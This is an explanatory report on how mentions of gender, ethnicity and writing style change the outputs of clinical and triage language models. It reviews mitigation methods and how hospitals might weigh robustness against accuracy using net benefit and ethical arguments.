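Philip Jarrett and colleagues used real patients whose later course they knew, so they could tell which of a model's two outputs was better. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they took emergency records from Stanford and the Boston hospital and paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse and should come first.

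Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient much more often than chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other, safer patient. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*).

Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

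Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two wordings often gave different facts. One pair, for example, contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which mixes tone with content. Still, heroin use on the same day does not seem like a reason to consider a patient less urgent.

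This is the best evidence so far on whether such reactions matter for patients, and it weakens the simplest form of the original concern. If "African American" in a note regularly lowered the priority of sick patients, a test of this size should have shown it. However, the null result covers race, language and insurance, but not gender. An effect that is inconsistent across models and hospitals can still harm patients if their hospital buys an affected model. The models also compared only two patients at a time, which is easier than ranking a full waiting room.

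A model that never reacts to ethnicity can still harm disadvantaged patients if it reacts to a label they carry more often, such as "frequent visitor". Suppose that 20% of deteriorating patients in one group carry this label and 10% in another, and that 9% of those who carry it lose their place because of it. The error then affects 1.8% of deteriorating patients in the first group and 0.9% in the second. People who have no regular doctor often use the emergency department instead, so the label is unlikely to be evenly spread across groups. A hospital that tests only swaps of gender and ethnicity would miss this problem.

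### How patients write

The way a patient writes can also affect the advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases in which gender was medically relevant. They changed each text in nine ways. Two changes swapped or removed the patient's gender. The others made the language more uncertain or more dramatic, added exclamation marks, typos or stray spaces, or put the text in all capitals or all lower case.

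Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered each version. The researchers recorded whether each reply recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or other resource. They sampled each reply three times, and the figures below are net of the changes that occurred when the text stayed the same. A harmful error here means that a model switched to recommending home management for a patient who clinicians had judged needed care.

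| Change to the text | Advice on managing at home changed | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| Gender swapped | +7.8 | +5.1 |
| Gender removed | +7.4 | +3.3 |
| Typos | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| Stray spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 |

Swapping the gender changed the advice about as often as inserting stray spaces did, allowing for a margin of about three points on each figure. Much of the apparent effect of gender may therefore come from changing the text at all. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the results as general brittleness and don't claim that a particular change will reliably push the advice in one direction.

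Brittleness can still hurt one group more than another. After the changes, women received incorrect advice from the models to manage at home more often than men did. With stray spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The women and men in these cases had different illnesses and questions, which may explain part of the gap. But a similar gap appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped the patients by the gender each model predicted. Earlier research also associates uncertain and dramatic language with female authors, so a woman could get worse advice because of her writing style even if she never mentions her gender.

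A language model made the more complicated edits and classified the replies, so some of the measured changes may come from mistakes in either step, though the researchers checked samples of both by hand. Overall accuracy on these cases hardly changed, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. In a separate test on 1,333 cases, some of them presented as conversations, every kind of edit lowered diagnostic accuracy, usually by six to nine points.

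### Harm in actual use

There appears to be no documented case of a deployed language model harming patients because it reacted to their gender or ethnicity. The best-documented harm from a deployed algorithm came from the cost-based tool that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, which read no clinical notes. All the results above come from experiments, most of which used invented patients.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* comes closest to testing a product in use. The researchers gave the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 60 cases under 16 sets of conditions. They found no significant demographic bias, but they had designed the test for other questions, and the confidence intervals were wide. According to a summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the tool rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, including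 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis. An error that common endangers patients from every group and could easily do more harm than any reaction to a demographic mention.

AI tools can also help the patients they might harm. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) describes a triage tool in use that helped nurses recognise critically ill patients more accurately and shortened the time patients spent in the department. Some groups could still have done worse despite these average improvements. *Evaluating the potential impact of AI on urinary tract infection diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) used past emergency records to compare a model with physicians in separate patient groups. The model overdiagnosed and underdiagnosed urinary infections less often than physicians in every group examined. A model that treats groups unequally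 may therefore still improve care for all of them if the doctors it assists make more mistakes than it does.

The lack of documented harm is only weakly reassuring, because this kind of harm is hard to see. In the invented hospital at the start of this section, the 0.4-point drop hurt three patients out of 10,000. If about 1,000 patients deteriorate in a normal year, chance alone can move that number up or down by 60, so three more would go unnoticed. Each of the three would look like a patient who scored just below 20% and happened to get worse. To find them, the hospital would have to run every note through the model again with the mention changed, list the 120 patients who lost a flag, and check what happened to each one.

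## Can sensitivity be reduced without losing accuracy?

Making a clinical language model less sensitive to gender and ethnicity need not reduce its accuracy. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, corrected a model's answers about hospital notes so that they depended less on the patient's gender and were right slightly more often. But most of the sensitivity remained, and methods that remove it completely also remove the reactions to gender and ethnicity that patients need.

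### Removing the mentions

The simplest method is to delete every demographic mention before giving the note to the model. The model then receives the same text whichever group the note mentioned, so the flip rate for that mention drops to zero. That figure would be misleading, though, because the rest of the note can still reveal the patient's ethnicity.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted words such as "African-American", "Black" and "Caucasian" from about 4.2 million nursing notes from the Boston hospital and one in New York. In the New York notes, they also deleted neighbourhoods and area codes that pointed to race. They then trained models to tell Black patients from White patients using the remaining text. The best model had an AUROC of 83% in Boston and 78% in New York. When they also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each group, the Boston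 AUROC fell only to 73%.

Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, and others came from what nurses chose to write. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. When 42 physicians each read ten of the edited notes, they guessed the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time. A doctor checking such notes would therefore probably not notice what a model could infer from them.

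Adam and colleagues also simulated the harm. They edited the notes of 4,028 real patients to give half of them an invented condition, and made White patients with the condition more likely to receive an invented treatment. A model trained on the edited notes reproduced about a third of the gap, so when treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, its recommendations differed by about 3 points. It was a simple model based on word counts, so a language model might reproduce more of the gap.

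The simulation had no version with race left in the notes, so we can't tell how much deleting it helped. The deletion may have made little difference, because few notes mention race. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that only 4.3% of their Boston discharge notes mentioned it.

Gender is mentioned in almost every note. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) tried to remove far more than pronouns. They ranked words by how unevenly they occurred in men's and women's notes, then deleted them starting with the most uneven. The list included "husband" and "daughter", and medical terms such as "hysterectomy".

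They then trained ClinicalBERT to recognise ten common conditions and, separately, to predict the patient's gender. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Deleting the top 268 words cut the score for gender from over 0.9 to about 0.2 but hardly affected the scores for most of the conditions. For six of the ten, the score didn't drop much until the researchers had deleted words that accounted for about 80% of the difference between men's and women's notes.

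The exception was urinary tract infection, which the model could no longer predict at all under the heaviest deletion. The model's score for it was only 0.23 before any deletion, but gender is also clearly medically relevant to this condition.

The fall to 0.2 probably overstates how much gender information was removed. On a smaller set of notes, deleting 20 obviously gendered words cut BERT's score for predicting gender from 0.94 to −0.06 after one pass through the training data. After ten passes the score was back to 0.88, because the model had learned to use other clues. Minot and colleagues also measured only how well a model can predict gender, not how much gender changes its diagnoses.

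### Training on swapped notes

Developers can instead leave the mentions in and train the model to ignore them. For every note in the training data, they add a copy with the patient's gender swapped and the same recorded outcome. Mentions of gender then no longer help to predict the outcome.

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a study outside medicine, reports that adding a pronoun-swapped copy of each sentence reduced the gap in accuracy between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points in the original model to 0.7. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 95.6%. The smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the model reacts less to gendered words.

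Training a clinical model on copies of notes with the patient's demographics swapped can teach it something false. If every note about a feverish girl were copied as a note about a circumcised boy, and vice versa, urinary infections would be equally common in both groups in the training data, and the model would recommend catheters for boys who don't need them.

A more flexible method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed it for models that detect toxic comments. One such model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. For clinical notes, the loss could be

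loss = Σᵢ L(pᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ wᵢ |gᵢ − gᵢ′|

The first sum is the usual one, where L measures how far the predicted probability pᵢ is from the recorded outcome yᵢ. In the second, gᵢ is the log-odds of the prediction for the original note and gᵢ′ is the log-odds for its swapped copy. A larger λ makes the model more stable, though it may then fit the records less closely. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the mention should make no difference to this prediction and 0 if it should.

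Without the weights, the penalty would be largest for the reactions that doctors most want to keep. If a model predicts a 22% risk of death for a man and 18% for an otherwise identical woman, the log-odds differ by 0.25. If it predicts a 10% probability of prostate cancer for a man and 0.01% for a woman, the log-odds differ by 7.0, making the penalty for this correct reaction 28 times as large as for the doubtful one.

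Garg and colleagues leave out pairs where the swap could change the correct label. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so in one version of their method they applied the penalty only to comments that human raters had judged harmless. For clinical notes, doctors would have to draw up the exemptions. Young made similar exclusions when testing models for the triage audit *EQUITRIAGE*, leaving pregnancy-related, testicular, ovarian, prostate and cervical complaints out of the gender swaps.

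Exempting a condition from the penalty is crude if the condition is merely more common in one group, because the model's prediction can then change by any amount when the patient's group is mentioned. Developers could instead penalise the model according to how far its predicted gap between groups is from the gap that good studies support. If women have twice the odds of a disease that men have, the target gap in log-odds would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

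In Garg and colleagues' tests, both the penalty and a version of deletion that replaced each identity word with a neutral marker made predictions more stable without significantly harming accuracy, though they sometimes shifted the balance between catching toxic comments and clearing harmless ones. Toxic comments are an easier case than clinical notes because a person's identity is rarely relevant to whether a comment is rude.

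Developers can train chat models in a similar way. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) proposes a method in which a teacher model first answers a medical question. The model being trained then answers versions of the question about different patients, and developers train it to prefer answers that agree with the teacher's. If the teacher's answer is biased, this training favors answers with the same bias.

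### Asking for fairness in the prompt

Most hospitals can't retrain a commercial chat model, but they can change the prompt. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this approach in radiology, and its results seem encouraging at first sight. The study tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups. The models diagnosed each version three times, either from a written description of the images or from the images themselves.

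The researchers also compared three prompts, for a total of 123,552 responses. In the basic prompt, they asked the model only for the most probable diagnosis. In the "self-consistency" prompt, they told it to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and in the third they told it to think step by step. Accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups in ten comparisons under the basic prompt, four under self-consistency and none under step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts.

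But Horiuchi and colleagues ran 288 comparisons without correcting for their number. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, and they found 14. With 96 comparisons per prompt, chance would produce about five for each. Finding ten for one prompt and none for another could still be due to chance, because the comparisons overlap. One unusually low score for Black women can produce four significant results, by making them differ from three other groups of women and from Black men.

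The gaps also remained with step-by-step reasoning. When Gemini worked from the images, it was right for 26.9% of Asian women and 24.7% of Black women. The researchers did not test whether the gaps differed between prompts, and they had no version of the cases without sex and ethnicity. The study is therefore weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces bias. Lee and colleagues' triage results also suggest a reduction, but they have their own problems.

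Step-by-step reasoning can also reduce a small model's accuracy. Sakib and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 16 diseases was present in a patient's discharge summary. A step-by-step prompt corrected 35.7% of its wrong answers but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong. The researchers counted any reply that matched none of the permitted answers as wrong, so some of these new errors may be formatting errors. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings made just 2.8% of its correct answers wrong, but because most answers had been correct, this still introduced more errors than it fixed.

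Ahsan and Wallace had better results with a direct instruction to disregard race. They tested two small Gemma models on five tasks, three with real hospital notes and two with the Q-Pain cases. Adding "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" narrowed the gap between the Black and White versions of a case in four tasks. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made a yes answer more likely for White patients.

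Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion because they used a different standard. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, award a scholarship or give someone priority for a kidney transplant. They first removed race and gender to find each model's "blind" answer. Then they put them back and measured how far the answer moved, in log-odds:

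| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, which the model gave without knowing the patient's group, even though the average differences between groups mostly shrank. Suppose a model recommends a scan 30% of the time when it doesn't know the patient's group, 35% of the time for one group and 25% for another. An instruction that moves both groups to 50% closes the gap between them but takes both further from the blind rate of 30%. Some of the movement may come just from adding words to the prompt.

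The table does not show that GPT-4.1 is more biased than the much smaller Qwen. A shift of 3.85 could take a probability from 99.99% to 99.5%, which would change no decision, while a shift of 1.34 could take one from 50% to 79%. Christian and Mazor also worded the prompts for the two models differently. They could read Qwen's scores for every possible next word, but OpenAI's service gave them only the top 20 for GPT-4.1, so they sometimes had to estimate its score for "yes" or "no".

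### Consulting a blind copy

Christian and Mazor instead give the model a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself, a method they call self-blinding. The model removes mentions of race and gender from the question, the copy answers it, and the model reads that answer before giving its own.

When the researchers supplied a correctly edited question, both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Their decisions came closer to the blind ones than under any instruction alone, and no longer significantly favoured any group. The models were less reliable when they had to decide whether to use the tool and write the question themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, or to imagine not knowing them, they used the tool in only 8% to 35% of cases. When they did use it, GPT-4.1 left a gendered pronoun in 18% to 33% of its questions to the copy, and Qwen in 65% to 78%.

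A hospital could avoid these failures by having an ordinary program edit the text and send it straight to the model. Self-blinding has the advantage of leaving a record of what the copy saw and whether the model overruled it. But the test used short general scenarios rather than clinical notes. A copy that reads a full note could still infer ethnicity from the clues that Adam and colleagues found, and it would lack the patient's gender when that matters. The 65 decisions had no correct answers, so the test can't measure how self-blinding affects accuracy.

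### Changing the model's internal representations

Each layer of a language model turns the text of a note into long lists of numbers, called activations. If researchers could find the activations that represent gender or ethnicity, they might be able to switch them off without editing the note.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for where OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters, represents a patient's gender and race. They copied activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into the model while it generated descriptions of patients with multiple sclerosis, whom it usually makes women. Inserting scaled-up copies at one position in a middle layer made every patient male. Race was harder to change because the model represented it in several places. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) likewise found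 information about race and ethnicity spread across the internal features of three other open models.

So far, this technique has been more useful for finding bias than for removing it. Ahsan and colleagues used it to assign a race to notes about women with anxiety without adding a word to the text. OLMo then judged Black patients to be at risk of depression about 8 percentage points more often than White patients.

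Ahsan and Wallace tried to remove models' sensitivity to race using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features. In the Gemma models, they found a feature that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening it made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent. The models' written explanations never mentioned race, so a doctor reading them could not have known that it had influenced the prediction.

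Switching the feature off worked well when the smaller model was generating fictional patients. The share of Black patients in its cocaine abuse cases fell from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% when the model was only instructed to avoid stereotypes. On the five more realistic tasks, switching off all the features related to race made no difference in three and reduced the gap only slightly in the other two. For uterine fibroids, the gap of 0.51 in log-odds fell by 0.05. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in real notes the model's representation of race is entangled with medical concepts, so removing one would damage the other.

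Sakib and colleagues avoid this problem with a method that does not try to detect gender. It checks whether "yes" or "no" scores higher at successive layers of the model. If the same answer leads in both early and late layers and its lead grows clearly, the method shifts the output further towards that answer. If "yes" leads throughout but its lead hardly grows, the method shifts the output towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

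On the discharge summaries, this corrected 17.7% of Llama's wrong answers and made 1.3% of its correct ones wrong, a net gain of 201 correct answers out of about 17,000. The flip rate for gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. For hypertension it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but for two of the 16 diseases it rose by more than three points.

The starting rate may be inflated, because the researchers changed the gender in the prompt but not in the note, so the two could contradict each other. The method has been shown to work only on models with seven or eight billion parameters and on questions with a fixed set of answers.

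### Is a trade-off forced?

How much accuracy a method loses depends on which reactions to gender or ethnicity it removes. If a model changes its answer to a yes-or-no question when only an irrelevant gender word changes, one of the two answers must be wrong, and correcting it makes the model both more accurate and less sensitive. Sakib and colleagues' correction fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on the stated gender, but only 4.9% of those that occurred whichever gender was stated.

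If a model's sensitivity to gender or ethnicity mentions reproduces label bias, any apparent loss of accuracy from removing it comes from scoring the model against biased records. Removing it makes the model worse at predicting illness only when the mention provides real medical information, as may have happened with urinary infections in Minot and colleagues' test.

Reducing sensitivity does not have to lower accuracy, but it often does when the method handles every patient and diagnosis the same way. When Sakib and colleagues applied their correction to all notes instead of selected ones, the share of correct "yes" answers that it made incorrect rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. The penalty with exemptions written by doctors is the most promising way to select which reactions to remove, but the evidence that it preserves accuracy comes from toxic comments and has yet to be reproduced on clinical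 notes.

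## How should a hospital weigh robustness against accuracy?

The choice depends first on the size of the difference in accuracy. PubMedBERT's lead of about 0.2 AUROC points over CORe may be noise. Even if the lead is real, PubMedBERT ranks only about two more pairs of patients correctly per thousand, which is a poor reason to accept a questionable change in its predictions when the word "transgender" appears. A large gain in accuracy can save lives in every group, and a hospital that rejects it because a demographic mention slightly changes the predictions may do more harm than those changes would.

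### When the gain is large

One system with a large gain in accuracy is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Its latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses each question and test based on the answers so far. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

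A gain of 47 points could outweigh a good deal of sensitivity to gender or ethnicity. If the system were right for 88% of men and 78% of women, women would still do far better than with a doctor who is right 36% of the time. But this argument works only if the gain reaches every group, and Microsoft does not seem to have shown that it does. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, breaks down the results by model and by the date of the case, but not by the patient's gender or ethnicity. Neither news report on the *Science* paper mentions such figures. The system could score 83% overall with no gain for one patient in ten, if it were right for 36% of that tenth and about 88% of everyone else.

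Results by group would help, but with only 304 cases they would be imprecise. For a group with 30 cases, a score of 83% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. A swap test could use every case and would be easy to add, because each case opens with a short description that usually gives the patient's age and sex.

In the simulation, when MAI-DxO requests a finding that is missing from the case file, another language model generates a plausible one. If the male and female versions of a case received different generated findings, the diagnosis might change for reasons unrelated to how MAI-DxO responds to gender. The testers would therefore have to keep these findings the same in both versions.

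The preprint also compares two systems between which robustness could reasonably have decided. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of the cases on its own and in 81.9% when it ran inside MAI-DxO without a budget limit. Nori and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant, although the average cost of the tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735 with MAI-DxO. A hospital could have given the difference in accuracy little weight and chosen based on cost and how much demographic mentions changed each system's answers.

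All these results come from simulated cases, and the physicians worked without the specialists they would normally consult. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital. Every patient in the 304 hard cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. A hospital needs that figure too, because a model that finds more illness may also raise more false alarms.

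### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the two in one number. If TP is the number of ill patients the model flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and t the risk above which the hospital acts, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor comes from the hospital's choice of threshold. If the hospital acts on every risk above 10%, it must consider acting on ten patients with a 10% risk about as good as leaving them alone. On average, one of the ten is ill and nine are not, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a correct flag.

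In this invented example, a hospital chooses between two models for 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority. In each group, 10% of patients are ill. The threshold is 10%. The last column gives the net benefit without dividing by n, so one unit is one ill patient correctly flagged.

| Model and group | Ill patients found | False alarms | Units of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
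| X, majority | 738 of 900 | 1,620 | 738 − 180 = 558 |
| X, minority | 70 of 100 | 135 | 70 − 15 = 55 |
| Y, majority | 729 of 900 | 1,620 | 729 − 180 = 549 |
| Y, minority | 80 of 100 | 180 | 80 − 20 = 60 |

Model X scores 613 units and Model Y scores 609. Y finds 809 ill patients and X finds 808, but X leads because it raises 45 fewer false alarms, and avoiding them is worth five units.

The totals hide a larger difference between the groups. With X, majority patients get 62 units per 1,000 people and minority patients get 55. With Y, the figures are 61 and 60. If the hospital gives every unit of benefit to the minority a weight w, Y wins when

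549 + 60w > 558 + 55w

which means w must be above 1.8.

Either model is far better than none. Flagging nobody would give a net benefit of zero, and so would flagging everybody, because the 9,000 false alarms would cancel out the benefit of finding all 1,000 ill patients. Minority patients gain 55 units even from the model that is worse for them.

Either model's lead could be due to chance. If X and Y disagree about 50 of the ill patients and 450 of the healthy ones, the margin of error on X's four-unit lead is about 15 units. Y's five-unit lead among minority patients has a margin of at least six. A hospital with these results would know that both models are useful but could not say with confidence which is better, overall or for minority patients.

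X's results also suggest that the hospital may be able to avoid the choice. X flags a smaller share of the minority than of the majority, both among ill patients (70% against 82%) and among healthy ones (15% against 20%). This pattern occurs when a model underestimates the risk for everyone in a group. Correcting the predicted risks might catch many of the missed cases but add some false alarms. The hospital should ask the developer about this before it accepts the gap as necessary for X's accuracy.

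### Whose benefit should count for more?

A hospital that trusts the numbers and wants to do the most good overall will prefer X. This approach counts every ill patient the same, whatever group she belongs to. Choosing Y means finding ten more ill people in the minority, missing nine more in the majority, and giving 45 healthy people a needless test. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that a fair choice is the one a person would make without knowing who she would turn out to be. Such a person would pick X, because it yields 61.3 units per 1,000 people and Y yields 60.9.

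However, this calculation assumes that finding an illness helps both groups equally, which may not be true because other people sometimes catch what the model misses. If nurses miss illness twice as often in the minority, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a correct flag is twice as likely to catch an illness they would have missed in that group. In the example, Y has the higher total if a correct flag does just 1.4 times as much good for an ill minority patient as for an ill majority patient, and false alarms do the same harm as before. So a hospital can choose Y without giving anyone special priority, but it needs evidence about who else would have noticed the illness, which few hospitals collect.

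Other people hold what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, even if it is no larger. This fits the common belief that a patient who has had worse care all her life has a stronger claim to the next improvement. In the example, the priority view favours Y if the hospital gives the minority's benefit a weight of 2, because Y then scores 669 and X scores 668.

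The hospital cannot work out from facts about the models whether the right weight is 1.2 or 3. It is easier to ask a committee that includes patients from the affected groups whether 1.8 is too high. Choosing Y would be easy to defend if the break-even weight were 1.1, but at 20 the hospital would be giving up a great deal of health for a small gain. Ethnicity is also a crude sign of who is worse off, since a prosperous minority patient would get the extra weight but a poor majority patient with no regular doctor would not.

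The third position treats robustness as a condition that a model must meet before anyone compares accuracy. The hospital sets a limit on medically unjustified reactions to mentions of gender or ethnicity, rejects any model that exceeds it, and takes the most accurate of the rest. The moral argument for this is that a patient should not get a worse assessment because of an irrelevant word, even if other people benefit. The practical argument is that a buyer who may trade robustness for accuracy will nearly always find some small gain that seems to justify it, and may do so again with the next model, so the same group could lose every time.

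A fixed limit can also be a mistake. Suppose a system finds the right diagnosis more than twice as often as doctors do in every group, but exceeds the limit by one percentage point. Rejecting it would hurt the patients the limit is meant to protect. But mentions of gender or ethnicity can change a model's answers so much that a hospital can't assume a big gain in accuracy will outweigh the effect. In Wong's headache test, for example, the gap between young men and young women reached 90 percentage points. A limit makes the most sense for effects that large, and when several models perform about equally well.

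The last option is to use for each group the model that serves it better. If the hospital used X for the majority and Y for the minority, it would get 558 + 60 = 618 units, the highest total of any option in the example. But it would have to know every patient's ethnicity, decide what to do with patients of mixed background, and maintain two systems. It would also be openly sorting patients by ethnicity, which needs a strong justification and legal advice.

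A simpler version is to use X only for majority patients and give minority patients the usual care. This would be right if X did worse for minority patients than the hospital's current practice, for instance because the developers had very few of them in their data. In the example, it would be wrong if the usual care means testing everybody or nobody, because X still gives minority patients 55 units. Excluding a group also means that the hospital collects no results for those patients, so the model may never become good enough to include them.

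None of these positions settles every case, but they disagree less often than it might seem. When one model is clearly better in every group, all the positions allow it unless it breaks a fixed limit. When the overall lead is as uncertain as X's four units, the argument from total benefit is too weak to justify rejecting the model that seems to serve the minority better. The choice is hard when a large, well-measured gain for one group comes with a well-measured loss for another. The hospital then has to decide how much weight to give each and be prepared to defend that decision.

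### The levelling-down objection

A developer could make X treat both groups alike by having it miss some of the ill majority patients it now finds. If it missed 108 of those 738 patients, it would find 70% of the illness in each group. The majority's net benefit would fall from 558 to 450, and no minority patient would be better off. Parfit used the term "levelling-down objection" for the complaint that anyone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in such a change.

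Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making models fair reach equality by making results worse for the groups that were doing better, sometimes without helping the others. In medicine, that can mean missed cancers. The danger is greatest when a developer reports only the gap between groups, because the gap can shrink by the same amount whether one group's results improve or the other's get worse.

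Y flags ten more ill minority patients than X does, so choosing it is not levelling down. The objection applies only when a loss of accuracy benefits nobody, and a hospital can check for that by comparing each group's results before and after the change.

The objection is also weaker when treatment is scarce. If a hospital can offer 500 visits a week and more than 500 patients need one, lowering some patients' scores gives their visits to others. That may still be a bad policy, but those other patients gain from it. Extra blood tests and written advice are rarely scarce.

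Some defenders of equality reply that unequal treatment is an insult even when it does the patient no harm, or that it destroys trust. The point about trust has some merit, because a patient who hears that the hospital's software works less well for her group may come in later next time. But deliberately missing 108 ill people would do little for trust either, and the hospital can include the harm to her health from a late visit in the benefits and harms it already compares.

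Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital could require a model to find at least 75% of ill patients in every group. X fails because it finds only 70% in the minority, and it can pass only by finding more of them, not by missing more ill majority patients. Even this rule can level down. If no available model meets it and the hospital therefore buys none, both groups lose what X offers. It would be better to use X for now, have a nurse review minority patients who score just below the threshold, and set the developer a deadline for reaching 75%.

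A limit on how much a model's output changes when gender or ethnicity is mentioned can also create equality by making the model worse for some patients, if it removes changes that those patients need. The limit should therefore apply only to changes that doctors have judged unjustified.

### What a swap test adds to results by group

Reliable results for each patient group already include much of the harm caused when a model reacts to a mention of gender or ethnicity. When X misses ill minority patients because a word in the note lowered their scores, those patients are among the 30 it fails to find. Subtracting a further penalty for the reaction would count the same harm twice. A hospital with good outcome data should therefore give that data more weight than any flip rate.

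The swap test can still explain the gap. Suppose the hospital removes the mention of ethnicity from the notes of the 100 ill minority patients, and X then finds 78 of them instead of 70. The mention accounts for eight of the missed patients, and the hospital may be able to fix that by editing the text before it reaches the model. If X still finds 70, the mention is not the cause, and the developers should look at how the notes describe these patients' symptoms or at how few of them were in the training data.

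A swap test can also reveal unequal treatment that average results hide. If the wording of Black patients' notes makes a model underestimate their risk by three points, and the word "Black" raises the estimate by three, the group's average will look right. Yet Black patients whose notes mention their ethnicity will get higher scores than equally ill Black patients whose notes don't.

*Disparity Laundering*, a recent study by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang, points to another gap in the usual checks. As described in SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), the researchers combined five open models with four ways of arranging the discussion between them to form 20 teams. The teams triaged 120 real emergency cases from the Boston hospital, in versions that described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or did not mention ethnicity. Adding the word "Black"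 made the team's decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and made no difference in the other three. They conclude that a team can treat patients differently by ethnicity even though its members pass checks of accuracy and group averages.

A hospital should test the whole system it will use, not just the models inside it. The experiment does not show that Black patients are worse off, because a more urgent rating gets a patient seen sooner. The more urgent rating may even offset staff's tendency to rate Black patients too low. The runs share the same cases and only five models, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. Even a shift that always goes in the same direction may be too small to matter.

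Outcomes by group are often missing or misleading. A new model has no local record. A small group may have too few ill patients for a useful estimate, and written advice may have no single right answer to score. Label bias may also make the records wrong for one group. In all these cases, a swap test is the earliest warning a hospital can get, and it can use every note on file even when testing for a group with only a handful of patients. But it is only a warning, and the hospital still has to find out whether the model's reaction to the swap changes anyone's care.

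### The legal minimum in December 2026

US law requires hospitals to pay attention to how models react to mentions of gender or ethnicity, but it sets no limit on those reactions. The main rule, 45 CFR § 92.210 (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools". It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the rule, a hospital must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify any tool it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that using each of these tools leads to discrimination.

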